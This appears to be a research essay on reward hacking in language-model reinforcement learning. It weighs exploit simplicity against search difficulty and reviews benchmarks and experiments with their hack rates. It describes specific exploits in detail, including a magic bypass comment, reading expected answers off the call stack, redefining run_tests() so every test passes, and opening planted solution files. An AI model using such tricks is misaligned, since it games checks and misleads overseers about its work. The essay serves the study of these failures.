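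A model choosing at random among ten commands, one of which causes a crash, will crash six times in a row once in a million attempts. The rule for this exploit takes only a few words to state, even if the designer asks for more crashes. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) notes that the description of a repetitive string grows only about as fast as the logarithm of its length. Going from 6 crashes to 600 therefore adds about seven bits to the description, but makes the sequence practically impossible to find by random search.

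For the typing errors, suppose each wrong entry is one of ten plausible mistakes. Listing all forty errors then takes about 133 bits. If each matching date is rewarded separately, a model that guesses gets its first reward after about ten tries and can find the rest one at a time. If the reward requires all forty to match, the chance of success per attempt is one in $10^{40}$.

Either loophole could be in the wrong cell. A model that writes buggy code may crash six times in a row by accident, so the crash loophole could be shallow in practice. And if the person who typed the answer key made the same mistake forty times, such as swapping day and month, the 133-bit list can be shortened to "swap day and month".

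### Passwords and hints

Lengthening a secret password increases both a loophole's description length and the search needed to find it, so it can't separate their effects. Suppose the checker passes any program with the right password in a comment. A password of four random lowercase letters takes 18.8 bits to specify and is one of 456,976 possibilities. A fifth letter brings this to 23.5 bits and 11.9 million possibilities. Each letter adds 4.7 bits and multiplies the number of possibilities by 26. If a model learns the two-letter password but never the six-letter one, a bias against complex exploits and a failure to find the password explain the result equally well.

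A hint can separate search depth from description length. If the task description contains the password, the model can find it immediately, while the checker's rule stays the same length. But a hint that is always there also changes what the model needs to learn, because "copy the odd-looking word from the second line" is a short rule that works for a password of any length. To test length fairly, the experimenter should show the hint in only some training tasks and count how often the model uses the password when the hint is missing. The model then has to store the password itself in its weights.

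Partial rewards shorten the search here, as they did for the answer key. If the checker gives a small reward for each correct letter in order, a model that keeps each letter it finds needs about 104 guesses to find a four-letter password, instead of hundreds of thousands.

### A proposal: tables of tag words

The following design changes the length of a rule while keeping the chance of a first reward the same. It is a proposal, so there are no results to report.

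Every solution must end with a comment containing one of 16 tag words, such as tree names. Each task has a heading that places it in one of 64 categories. A correct solution earns the reward with any tag. The loophole is that a wrong solution also earns it if its tag matches a hidden rule.

The rule is a table that the experimenter fills in at random, with one tag for each of $c$ groups of categories. Each tag is one of 16 words, so it takes 4 bits to specify, and the table takes $4c$ bits. With $c=1$, the same tag works everywhere. With $c=8$, each group of eight categories shares a tag, and with $c=64$, every category has its own. The model sees the same tasks and headings in all three versions.

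| Entries in the table | Length of the rule | Chance that a random tag matches | Expected matches per entry in 256 wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 bits | 1 in 16 | 16 |
| 8 | 32 bits | 1 in 16 | 2 |
| 64 | 256 bits | 1 in 16 | 0.25 |

This design avoids most of the measurement problems above. The table didn't exist during pretraining, so it can't be familiar to the model. A random table is also very unlikely to have a hidden pattern that would shorten its description. For any coding scheme we fix before drawing the table, fewer than one table in 500 can be shortened by ten bits or more. Writing the name of a tree is easy, so inability is unlikely to affect the results, and a model has little reason to refuse.

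The starting model may write some tree names more often than others, though. If it writes "oak" half the time, a one-entry table containing "oak" is much easier to find than one containing "hornbeam". The experimenter can fine-tune the model beforehand to choose tags evenly, or repeat the experiment with several random tables. In either case, the experimenter should sample the model to check how often it writes each tag.

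To make the exploit rarer without changing the rule, the checker can reward only some of the matches. If it accepts one match in eight, a wrong solution with a random tag passes once in 128 attempts instead of once in 16. The checker should make a new random draw for each match, because a fixed list of accepted tasks would be an additional rule for the model to learn. Rewarding fewer matches also makes the exploit less attractive, because a model that knows the whole table is rewarded for only an eighth of its wrong solutions. Comparisons between short and long tables should therefore use the same fraction for both.

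#### What a learner with no preference would do

The last column of the table shows why we can't just compare when the model learns each version. With 256 wrong solutions per training step, the single entry in the shortest table gets 16 rewarded matches per step, while each entry in the longest, 64-entry table gets about one every four steps. A model would therefore learn the 64-entry table later even if training had no preference for short rules.

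This is a familiar problem in the theory of contextual bandits, in which a learner sees a context, picks an action and finds out the reward for that action only. Here the contexts are the categories and the actions are the tags. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) analyzes a learner that treats each context as a separate problem. The reward it loses over $T$ rounds, compared with always choosing the best action, grows no faster than

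$$\sqrt{K\,C\,T\ln T}$$

for $K$ actions and $C$ contexts. Dividing by $T$ gives the average loss per round. Ignoring the logarithm, a learner with 64 contexts needs 64 times as many rounds to get the same guarantee on its average loss as a learner with one. *A Survey on Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (2015) gives the reason: learning about one context doesn't help with the others. A cleverer algorithm can't remove the cost in general either. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) derives a worst-case lower limit that also grows with the square root of the number of contexts.

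The softmax model from the previous section gives a similar result. If the learner averages its updates over the whole batch, the probabilities for each of 64 categories change 1/64 as fast as they would with only one category. So if the one-entry table takes 5 steps to reach a given level of use, the 8-entry table takes 40 and the 64-entry table takes 320.

The experimenter should therefore compare the real model with a simulated learner that keeps a separate set of 16 probabilities for each entry, receives the same sequence of tasks, and learns by the same algorithm. The experimenter tunes the simulated learner's speed until it matches the real model on the one-entry table, then uses it without further tuning to predict when the real model will learn the 8-entry and 64-entry tables. If the real model learns the long table much later than predicted, that is possible evidence for the simplicity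 hypothesis. If it learns the table earlier, something it learned in one category probably helped in others.

Real networks can also learn slowly because of interference between the things they are learning. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) studied reinforcement learners that use the same weights for several things at once. Such a learner can get stuck on a series of plateaus, learning one thing at a time even though learning them in parallel would be faster. A delay on the 64-entry table might come from this interference, which becomes the more likely explanation if the model picks up categories one after another with long plateaus in between.

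The long table also has a short approximation. In a random table with 64 entries and 16 tags, the most common tag typically appears seven or eight times. A model that always writes this tag is rewarded for about one wrong solution in eight, twice as often as by guessing, and it may settle on that strategy. A designer can prevent this by using every tag exactly four times, though this shortens the rule's description from 256 bits to about 223. Leaving the approximation in could be informative, since a model that prefers simple rules should tend to stay with it.

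### Djinn

Researchers have already built some sets of loopholes that differ in difficulty. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* introduced one called djinn, which had about 750 programming problems and 26 types of exploit. A later version has about 1,200 problems. For each type, a program called a validator decides whether a solution passes, and it is vulnerable only to that exploit. A separate secure validator checks whether the solution really works. A solution counts as a hack if it passes the vulnerable validator but fails the secure one.

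EleutherAI describes the exploits as ranging from trivial to relatively difficult for the best open-source coding models of the time. These are some of them:

- **Exit signal:** this is the early exit from the date-reading task.
- **Magic comment:** the validator skips all tests if the code contains the string `BYPASS_VERIFICATION_CHECK`.
- **Own test cases:** the validator uses the test cases that the solution supplies, so the solution supplies ones that match its wrong output.
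- **Call stack:** the validator keeps the expected answers in its own variables, and the solution climbs up through the running program to read them.
- **Changed inputs:** the validator works out the expected answers after running the solution on the same data, so the solution can change the data to a case whose answer it knows.

Each validator has one planted flaw, so an experimenter can study an exploit without a shorter one competing for the same reward. In early versions, though, some vulnerable validators tested so little that honest programs with bugs passed and looked like hacks. EleutherAI later excluded two of its ten test types from the main analysis because ordinary bad code often triggered them.

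Djinn is less suitable for separating length from search. Nobody has assigned its exploit types a length in bits or a number of steps, and most of them earn reward after a single submission, so the half of the grid for deep searches is nearly empty. The types also differ in familiarity, since many programmers have used an exit command but few have written code that climbs the call stack. The number of problems per type is uneven too. In the later version, the changed-inputs exploit, which EleutherAI gives as an example of a difficult one, has only two problems, while another type has 125.

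The problem descriptions also contain hints, which a language model wrote to look like notes on the evaluation method, debugging output or file-system exploration. Each hint gives enough information to carry out the exploit. A model would practically never guess a 25-character magic comment, so that exploit is trivial only because of the hint. An experimenter could run the same problems with and without hints to change the search without changing the validators. When EleutherAI fine-tuned a model on some exploit types, the other types that appeared late were generally more complicated, though EleutherAI says the pattern isn't clear-cut.

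### Hack-Verifiable TextArena

Hack-Verifiable TextArena, the test environment from *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, comes closer to a graded scale of search depth. It adds a simulated file system to a collection of text games and automatically records when a model opens a planted file. The table shows how its Wordle experiment hid the answer at each of six levels.

| Level | Where the solution is | What changes from the level before |
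|---|---|---|
| 0 | In the home folder, and the instructions give its location | |
| 1 | In the home folder, among other files | The hint disappears |
| 2 | One folder down | One more folder to open |
| 3 | Two folders down, with decoys at every level | One more folder and more decoys |
| 4 | In a denser tree of folders and files | More decoys |
| 5 | In a tree as dense as level 4, but encrypted, with the key in a separate folder | The model must find the key and decrypt the file |

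Levels 1 to 4 mostly make the search harder, while level 5 also makes the exploit longer. Moving from level 0 to level 1 removes only a hint about the file's location. The file stays in the home folder, where a single command lists it. Yet this change accounts for the entire drop in Qwen 3.6 and Kimi 2.5, which hacked only at level 0. The steady decline across levels came from the other three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Besides saving the models a search, the hint may have seemed to permit the exploit, since a model might reasonably take an instruction that gives a file's location as permission to read it.

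Each model had 30 trajectories (runs of one or more games) at each level, which is too few to measure a small propensity to hack. A model that never hacks in 30 trajectories could still have a true rate as high as 9.5% (the 95% upper confidence limit). Qwen and Kimi each had no hacks in 150 trajectories across levels 1 to 5, which lowers the limit to about 2%. At that rate, a training run of 76,800 rollouts would still contain about 1,500 hacks.

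Those zeros don't carry over to other games. The study's leaderboard covers 11 games with a hidden solution, and the file is at level 2 by default. Qwen hacked in 12% of trajectories, Kimi in 1.8%, GPT-5 Codex in 23.6%, Gemini in 7.2% and Claude in 1.8%. Another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, hacked in 56.3%.

A separate experiment kept the loopholes the same and made the honest task harder. Models had six to two guesses in Wordle, three to seven disks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and 5 to 50 random moves to undo in a sliding-tile puzzle. With ten trajectories for each combination, the hack rate rose with difficulty for most models and games, as it did in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*. Experiments that grade exploits therefore have to keep the honest task constant, because its difficulty also affects the hack rate.

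The study evaluated finished models and trained none, so it can't show whether a model that found the encrypted file and earned a reward for it would keep using it. When three of the models played ten Wordle games in a row in one conversation, with memory of the earlier games, they often needed several games to find the file but almost always used it again after the first time. Their weights didn't change, so they repeated the hack because of memory rather than reinforcement.

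A follow-up with more realistic tasks doesn't fill this gap either. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) added a folder called `admin/`, containing the solution and the tests, to 89 programming tasks. It varied how explicitly the instructions warned against using the folder, but not how easy the folder was to find. Without a warning, five models opened the planted files in 23% to 48% of tasks. The most explicit warning told the models not to read `admin/`, which also revealed where to look, but GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never opened the files under this warning. The search was already easy for these models, so the prohibition affected their behavior much more than the hint did.

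Roth and colleagues also ran four of the models on two other benchmarks. In ImpossibleBench, the tests contradict the task description, so a model can pass only by writing code to fit those tests. All four models hacked in 78% to 100% of tasks. In *EvilGenie* (2025), where agents can hardcode the test answers or edit the test files, the same models hacked in at most 2% of cases. Writing answers for specific tests is a short, shallow exploit in both benchmarks, so its place in the grid wouldn't have predicted how often these models use it.

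## Supervised experiments with simple and complex cues

In reinforcement learning, a model has to produce an exploit before training can favor it. Supervised learning removes that obstacle, because every example comes with its correct answer, or label. The experimenter can build each example so that two different cues, or properties of the input, each predict the label. If the network then learns one cue and ignores the other, a failure of search can't be the reason.

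The main experiments of this kind date from 2020 to 2023 and used networks far smaller than today's language models. They are still worth knowing in detail because they found a strong bias and used better controls than most work on reward hacking.

### One cut or several stripes

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which each example is a list of 50 numbers with one of two labels, plus or minus. One of the numbers is a simple, linear cue. It lies between 0.1 and 1 for plus and between −1 and −0.1 for minus, so a single cut at zero separates the labels. The other 49 are "slab" cues, for which the labels alternate in stripes along the number line. Separating the labels takes four cuts for a cue with five stripes and six for a cue with seven. Each cue alone predicts the label perfectly.

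The team measured a cue's complexity by the fewest straight pieces a perfect decision boundary needs. The linear cue needs one, five stripes need four and seven stripes need six. This measure depends only on the data, so the networks could have turned out to rely on the complex cues rather than the simple ones.

Before comparing the cues, the team checked that networks could learn the complex ones. With the linear cue removed and the same number of examples, the networks reached 100% accuracy using the slabs, so neither dataset size nor network design prevented them from learning the complex cues.

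Shah and colleagues then trained networks on all the cues together and used a randomization test to find out which cues the networks relied on. The test shuffles a cue's values among the examples, which breaks its link to the label but leaves the rest of each example unchanged. A drop to chance performance means the network depended on that cue, and no change means the network did not use it. They scored how well each network ranked plus examples above minus examples, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Shuffling the linear cue lowered the score to about 0.5, while shuffling all the slab cues at once left it at 1.0.

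A network with 2,000 hidden units still relied entirely on the linear cue even when there were 249 slab cues and only one linear one. The result held for several kinds of network, three optimizers and four activation functions. In a version with pictures, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photo of a car or a truck, and four standard image networks used only the digit. One of them, GoogLeNet, could classify the photos with 95.4% accuracy when they were the only cue.

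So gradient descent can fail to use a rule that fits every training example. This is the strongest support for the simplicity hypothesis in this literature, but it doesn't show that the number of cuts caused the result. The stripes are symmetric around zero, so a slab cue has the same average for both labels and no linear correlation with them. The linear cue therefore probably gives a much stronger signal at the start of training, and once the network classifies everything correctly, there is little pressure to learn anything else. This head start could explain the result, much as it does when a common exploit beats a rare one.

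Two further experiments by the same team make the head start a less complete explanation. In one, a single five-stripe cue competed with many seven-stripe cues. Neither kind of cue correlates linearly with the label, and the team also matched the spread of values between the two labels. The networks still used only the five-stripe cue, though this may be because they learn it faster.

The other experiment gave the head start to the complex cues. The team trained a network on seven-stripe cues until it was perfectly accurate, replaced an unused cue with a linear one, and trained the network further. The network still relied partly on the stripes but also started using the linear cue. When the team blended the trained weights with at least an equal share of random ones before the second phase, the network came to rely on the linear cue alone. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to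 seeding an exploit. If only the head start mattered, the complex rule should have survived intact. It didn't, although Shah and colleagues suggest that the network may have switched partly because its training loss wasn't yet zero.

#### When the simple cue is worse

Shah and colleagues also changed the linear cue so that it could predict only 95% of labels, while each seven-stripe cue still predicted all of them. Networks of six sizes reached 94% to 95% accuracy on new data, and the randomization test showed that they relied on the linear cue alone. A search over 180 combinations of training settings didn't change this.

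Most of the networks classified over 99% of their training examples correctly. The linear cue gets only 95% right, so they must have memorized many of the exceptions, which left few errors to push them toward the better cues. A stronger penalty on large weights prevented the memorization, and the networks then stayed at 95% on both training and new data, even after ten million updates. This looks like a preference for the linear cue even though other cues are more accurate, unless the penalty also made the stripes harder to learn.

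This result also fits poorly with the optimistic argument about chatbots, because here the bias toward simplicity favored the flawed cue and made the networks worse at the task.

### Training on each loophole alone

Exploit experiments should first check that the model can learn each loophole on its own, as Shah and colleagues did with their cues. For the date task, the experimenter would train one copy of the model with only the early exit open, another with only the answer key open, and a third with both. If the model learns the answer key when it is the only loophole but not when the early exit is also open, there is a preference to explain. If the model never learns the answer key even when it is the only loophole, the absence of that exploit from the combined run isn't evidence of a preference.

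The check is less conclusive in reinforcement learning, though. Every example that Shah and colleagues used contained the slab cues, so a network that failed on them alone would have been unable to learn them with that data and training. A language model could fail on the answer key alone because it never got through all six steps. The experimenter therefore also needs to count rewarded occurrences in the single-loophole run. If the model still fails after 500 of them, that is evidence that it has trouble learning the exploit rather than finding it.

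Bell and Sagun (2023), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, quantified the same comparison. They trained an image network to tell flowers from aquatic mammals, an easy pair, and medium-sized mammals from carnivores, a harder pair. Then they combined the pairs into one task with equal numbers of examples from each. The network eventually classified every training image correctly, but on new images the accuracy gap between the pairs was larger than when it had learned each pair separately. Bell and Sagun divide the gap from combined training by the gap from separate training and call the result the amplification factor.

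One could calculate the same factor for exploits, but would have to interpret it differently. Suppose a model uses the short exploit in 90% of rollouts when trained on it alone and the long one in 80%, and when both are available it uses them in 85% and 5%. The gap grows from 10 points to 80, a factor of eight. But if a rollout can contain only one of the exploits, using the short one in 85% of rollouts leaves at most 15% for the long one, so most of that growth was unavoidable. Bell and Sagun's groups didn't compete for the same images in this way.

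Their paper also gives a reason to repeat the single-loophole runs for every model: an exploit that one model learns easily could be hard for another. The pairs of classes that were hard varied between networks, and the distance between two classes' average images, which depends only on the images, explained only about 6% of the variation in accuracy.

### Short rules that are hard to learn

The slab cues are both more complex than the linear cue and harder to learn. But complexity and difficulty of learning can differ completely, as two rules about strings of zeros and ones show.

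Majority and parity are two rules that can label a string of 50 random bits using only three chosen positions. Under the majority rule, the label is whichever value appears at least twice among the three bits. Under the parity rule, the label is 1 if an odd number of the three bits are ones and 0 otherwise. There are 19,600 ways to choose three positions out of 50, so naming them takes about 14.3 bits under either rule, and the two rules are about equally short to define. They differ in how much a learner gains from knowing part of the answer.

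| Correct positions known | Best accuracy on majority | Best accuracy on parity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| One | 75% | 50% |
| Two | 75% | 50% |
| All three | 100% | 100% |

A learner can find the majority rule by checking each of the 50 bits separately. The three relevant bits agree with the label 75% of the time and the others 50%, a difference that is unmistakable after a thousand examples. Under the parity rule, every bit agrees with the label half the time, and so does the parity of any wrong pair or triple. The data are still enough to identify the right triple, because each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong ones, and after 25 examples almost certainly only one candidate is left. But a learner that works by testing candidates may have to go through thousands of triples to find it.

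In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) cite a theorem that any learner working from noisy averages over the data, as gradient descent does, needs on the order of $n^k$ of those averages to learn a parity of $k$ bits out of $n$. They trained 15 kinds of network on parities of two, three and four bits out of 10, 20 and 30. Given a suitable learning rate, every kind solved every problem within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its trials. The number of steps grew roughly as $n$ raised to a multiple of $k$, and faster than that for longer strings.

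If the number of training steps grew exactly as $n^k$, going from three relevant bits out of 30 to four would make training 30 times as long, while the information needed to specify their positions would grow only from 12.0 bits to 14.7. An experimenter who saw a delay like that between two exploits, and knew only that the later one was slightly longer, could easily mistakenly attribute the delay to a preference for short rules.

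The networks' error typically stayed at chance level for most of training and then fell suddenly. Barak and colleagues argue that the networks were learning gradually, not searching blindly until they got lucky. The weights on the relevant bits grew slowly from the beginning, but this had no visible effect on the error until those weights overtook the others. If the networks had been guessing, some would have succeeded almost immediately, but none did in a million trials. Making a network much wider, which should amount to more guesses at once, also stopped helping after a point.

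A sudden onset in reinforcement learning could have either cause. The logs usually show which, because they record whether the model was already producing the rewarded behavior before the onset.

The two rules would also work well as a pair of planted loopholes. Suppose each programming task has a heading with 50 yes-or-no fields, and a wrong solution passes if it ends with the right one of two tag words. The right tag is determined by the majority of three of the fields in one version and by their parity in the other. A model that picks tags at random gets half of them right in both versions, so initial exposure is equal, and the two rules have the same description length. If the model learns the majority rule but not the parity rule, the difference can't be due to the length of the rule or a shortage of rewarded attempts. This would be the case described earlier, in which a model collects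 plenty of reward that doesn't lead it to the full rule. A language model that reasons in writing might do better than the small networks, since it has read about parity and could deliberately test for it.

### Easy to extract or short to describe?

Pretraining changes which cues a network can pick up quickly. Simple classifiers can read rich grammatical information out of a pretrained language model's internal representations, but after fine-tuning, the same model often relies on crude shortcuts. To explain this, *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) proposes that two factors predict whether a fine-tuned model will use a cue: how easily the cue can be extracted after pretraining, and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide for or against it.

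*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) describes a related result by Hermann and Lampinen (2020). When two image features predicted the label equally well, networks usually came to represent the one that had been easier to read out linearly before training. In some cases they relied on a less predictive feature because its relationship to the label was linear and the more predictive feature's wasn't.

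The 2023 study then independently varied how well each cue predicted the label and how easy it was to extract. Each example contained two hidden numbers, which the team spread across 100 inputs. The sign of the "core" number matched the label 90% of the time, and the sign of the "shortcut" number matched it less often or, in some runs, equally often. To make the shortcut easier to extract, the team multiplied its contribution to the inputs by up to 64. They compared each network with the statistically best classifier for the same data, because some use of the shortcut is optimal when the two numbers are correlated.

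When the shortcut was amplified enough, networks relied on it more than on the core number, even though the shortcut was less accurate. This bias grew with network depth and was relatively small in networks without nonlinear activation functions. An image network behaved similarly when the two cues were the colors of a circle and a square and the circle was larger.

Amplifying a cue doesn't make its rule any shorter, which matters for the simplicity hypothesis. Both rules in the main experiments take a weighted sum of the inputs and check its sign. Color is no simpler to describe on a large circle than on a small square. So networks can strongly prefer one cue over another of equal description length, and some of what researchers call simplicity bias may be a preference for whatever produces a large signal early in training. If that is also true of exploits, their length in bits could be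 a poor guide to which ones a model learns.

### What carries over to reinforcement learning

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, repeated Lovering and colleagues' test with reinforcement learning. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, continued film reviews and earned reward for a positive continuation if the prompt contained a target cue and for a negative one if it didn't. In one task, the target cue was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the word "review" in front of the rating was a misleading cue that could appear with it.

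The team measured how easily GPT-2 could detect a cue by training a classifier on the model's internal representations and calculating how many bits were needed to transmit the classifier and the correct answers. They call this the cue's minimum description length, but it measures how easily the cue can be extracted, not the length of an exploit's rule.

When the target cue and the misleading cue always appeared together in training, the model's later behavior depended on which was easier to extract. On test prompts with only one of the cues, the model earned more reward in tasks where the target cue was relatively easy. Counterexamples with only the misleading cue could correct the model, but it needed more of them when the target cue was harder. In three tasks of increasing difficulty, the model needed counterexamples in 1%, 5% and 50% of the training prompts before it reliably stopped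 relying on the misleading cue.

This shows that the bias isn't confined to supervised learning. The experiment doesn't test whether models fail to find exploits, because both cues were in the prompt and GPT-2 could already write positive and negative reviews. Cruz and colleagues also discarded runs in which the model failed to earn high reward on prompts with neither cue. That was reasonable for their question, but a study of search would need to keep those runs, because it would measure failures to find rewarded behavior.

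The slab cues were present in all 50,000 examples throughout training, so lack of exposure can't explain why some networks ignored them. It could help explain an unused exploit in ordinary reinforcement learning, where a rare exploit may turn up only a few times in a whole run.

Cues also differ from exploits in that a network can benefit from using several at once. The linear cue and the slabs always indicate the same label, and Shah and colleagues note that using both would make the network more robust. Most exploits are alternatives. For example, a program that exits before the tests run gains nothing from also looking up the answers. A model dropping a redundant exploit is therefore less surprising than a network ignoring a compatible cue, and is weaker evidence of a bias.

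An experimenter could bring the supervised design into reinforcement learning by making the rewarded output fit two rules. For example, the heading of each programming task could contain a color and a list of numbers, where a short rule maps the color to the tag word that makes a wrong solution pass, and a long rule maps the numbers to the same word. Any solution with the right tag fits both rules, so the model would be exposed to them equally throughout training, whatever it does. The experimenter would then test the model on headings where the color and the numbers indicate different tags. Separate runs with only one cue would first establish that the model can learn each rule. However, the design covers only the rule for choosing an output. Writing the tag takes one step under either rule, so the result wouldn't show how training treats an exploit that takes six steps.

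## Leaving models to find rare exploits unaided

The most direct way to test whether a language model discovers an exploit is to plant a loophole and train the model without mentioning it. The experimenter first samples the starting model to measure how often it already uses the exploit. During training, a program labels every rollout without affecting the reward, so the experimenter can record when exploitation begins. The experimenter also trains a second copy with the loophole closed to see how often the behavior appears anyway.

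Measuring the propensity takes many rollouts. If the exploit appears $k$ times in the sample, the estimate has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{k}$. Measuring a rate of one in 1,000 to within a third therefore takes about ten occurrences, or about 10,000 rollouts.

### Secret words in forest stories

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a version of this experiment that costs less than a dollar per run. The company, which hosts reinforcement learning runs for other people, trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, for 100 steps with a batch size of 128. The reward had a visible part for the task in the prompt and a hidden part for using a secret word:

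$$\text{reward} = (1-w)\cdot\text{visible} + w\cdot\text{hidden}$$

The hidden part is 1 if the response contains the word and 0 otherwise, and $w$ is its weight. The prompt doesn't mention that including the word increases the reward.

To study rarity, Prime Intellect asked for stories about an ancient forest. When it rewarded several words at once, the words people associate with forests became more frequent first. It then rewarded one word per run and recorded when half the stories contained it.

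| Secret word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

All six rules have the same description length, since picking any one word from a list of 50,000 takes about 16 bits. A preference for short rules therefore can't explain why "Tuesday" took so much longer than "midnight", but the difference in propensity can. "Tuesday" may also have been slow because the model had to change more of the story to use it. "Copper" fits easily into a forest story, for example as a copper key, while "Tuesday" seems to have required a different kind of story. As "Tuesday" spread, nine other words that Prime Intellect was tracking shifted by more than five percentage points, including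 a 20-point rise for "iron". Training on "copper" changed almost nothing else.

Prime Intellect concludes that "there is no rarity floor for hacks", meaning that a low starting rate delays an exploit but doesn't prevent it. The experiment didn't test this for very rare exploits. If the batch size counts rollouts, each run had 12,800 of them, and a word that starts at 0.16% would turn up about 20 times even if training never made it more common. An exploit with a one-in-100,000 starting rate would have had only a 12% chance of appearing in such a run, and the one-in-a-million answer key about 1.3%. If the batch size instead counts prompts, with several rollouts each, all three would be more likely to appear.

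Knowing that an exploit's probability is above zero also doesn't help much, because a language model gives some probability to almost every text. In the softmax model from earlier, the time a rare exploit needs to become common is roughly inversely proportional to its starting probability. By that estimate, a word at one in 100,000 would take about 150 times as long as "Tuesday", or more than 15,000 steps. In the unseeded run by Lyu and colleagues, exploiting answers were about 24 times rarer than "Tuesday", and none took hold in 300 steps. Prime Intellect's results support the narrower claim that a small model will pick up a one-word exploit that it already produces about once in every few hundred rollouts.

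The relationship between rarity and speed is less certain than it looks in the table. All six starting shares are multiples of 1/640, so Prime Intellect may have sampled 640 stories and found "Tuesday" in one. One hit in 640 would be compatible with a true rate from about one in 25,000 to one in 115. At the low end, the word would appear only about once every two runs, so its rapid spread suggests a higher rate. Prime Intellect says that above 1%, each doubling of the starting share saves three to five steps, and that the relationship flattens below 1%. But "Tuesday" started at half the share of "copper" and took more than twice as long, which isn't flat. A few hits per word are also too few to establish the shape of the curve.

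### How the honest task changes the onset

Prime Intellect also kept the secret word fixed as "silver" and changed how it calculated the visible reward. The prompts in these runs asked for short texts that followed a list of rules, such as using no commas and writing exactly five sentences.

| What the visible reward required | Visible reward during training | Steps until half the responses contained the word |
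|---|---|---|
| Following every rule at once | Stayed near 0 | 38 |
| Following only the easiest rule | At its maximum from the start | 47 |
| Following any one rule | At its maximum from the start | 51 |
| Following as many of the rules as possible | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Following as many of seven rules as possible | Rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

All five runs used the same prompts and the same weight for the hidden reward, yet onset came twice as late in one run as in another. Prime Intellect explains this as competition between the two parts of the reward. When the model can steadily improve at the honest task, most differences in reward between its attempts come from that task. When the task is hopeless or already solved, only the secret word makes one attempt score higher than another.

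The effect can be large if training divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does. Suppose one response in a group of eight contains "silver" and all eight get the same visible reward. That response has an advantage of about +2.5, however small the hidden reward is. If the hidden reward is 0.1 and the visible reward varies between responses with a standard deviation of 0.1, the advantage averages only about +0.8.

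In another run, Prime Intellect added a rule against words containing the letter "v", which forbade "silver", yet the model used "silver" more readily than before. The rule made a high visible reward harder to reach, so the visible reward soon stopped improving and the hidden reward was the main one left to gain. A developer who adds a check against a known exploit could likewise encourage the exploit if the check also makes the honest task much harder.

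Warning the model against the exploit can also backfire. "Silver" took off at step 64 without any extra instruction, at step 41 with an instruction not to write about metals or metallic colors, and at step 51 with permission to optimize for any scoring pattern. In a three-billion-parameter model, the warning again led to the earliest onset (step 53, against 66 without it), while the model with permission didn't reach the threshold within 100 steps. Prime Intellect suspects that mentioning metals makes "silver" more likely even when the instruction forbids them. Counting how often the untrained model writes "silver" under each instruction could test this. If the warning already raises that count, the earlier onset is just an effect of the model's higher initial propensity to write the word.

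In every run where the exploit took hold, the word's frequency stayed near zero for a while and then rose to about half of all responses in roughly 20 steps. So when onset comes late, most of the delay is in the phase when the model rarely produces the exploit. Prime Intellect also found that the hidden reward varied most within groups around onset. This is mostly because a yes-or-no outcome varies most when it happens half the time, and the peak in variation wouldn't give a developer much advance warning.

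### Overwriting the tests

In *Steering RL Training*, Wong and colleagues planted a loophole that a programmer could easily leave by accident. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on medium and hard puzzles from the programming site LeetCode. The prompt names the function that checks each solution, `run_tests()`, but doesn't show its code. If the model's answer defines its own `run_tests()`, that version replaces the real one, and the model can write it so that everything passes.

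Before training, the model exploited the loophole or tried to in 0.09% of its responses. Each run had 200 steps of 256 rollouts, so at that rate an attempt would occur about once every four steps, or 46 times in a run. Wong and colleagues count a run as hacked once exploits outnumber correct solutions in a training step. This happened after about 80 to 100 steps in every run they observed with the loophole open and no countermeasures. By then, the starting rate alone would have produced about 20 attempts, though some would have failed to earn the reward.

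After training, the models exploited the loophole in 79% of responses to new problems. In another 14% they solved the problem correctly but still wrote their own test function. Models that trained with the loophole closed almost never did either, so the reward caused the change. The test function also had various names in the new problems, such as `verify_answer`, so the models had not just memorized the string `run_tests`.

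The onsets are close together, but they come from only three random seeds. Deng and colleagues later studied the same loophole with ten runs for each of eight training setups. When they split each set of ten in half, the median onset of one half differed from that of the other by 23.5% on average. They also defined onset differently, as the point when half of all rollouts were hacks. Wong and colleagues defined it as the point when exploits overtook correct solutions. That could happen well before half the rollouts were exploits, because the untrained model solved only about 20% of the training problems. Onset steps from the two studies aren't directly comparable.

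This experiment shows that a model can find an exploit it almost never used before training, without a hint that the exploit exists. It is weaker evidence about complexity. The exploit took little searching to find, because writing tests is a normal part of programming and the prompt supplies the function's name. The problems were also hard enough that most honest attempts failed, which gave an accepted exploit a large advantage.

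Wong and colleagues count several exploits of different lengths as one. In the shortest version, the test function contains only `pass`, a command that does nothing. In longer versions, the model writes incorrect test cases that match its incorrect solution, or a comparison function that never raises an error. All earn the same reward. Wong and colleagues list the versions but don't say how common each one was. Counting them at each step of training would show whether the short versions displaced the long ones, and whether they did so by more than their head start would explain.

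### When reinforcement learning finds little

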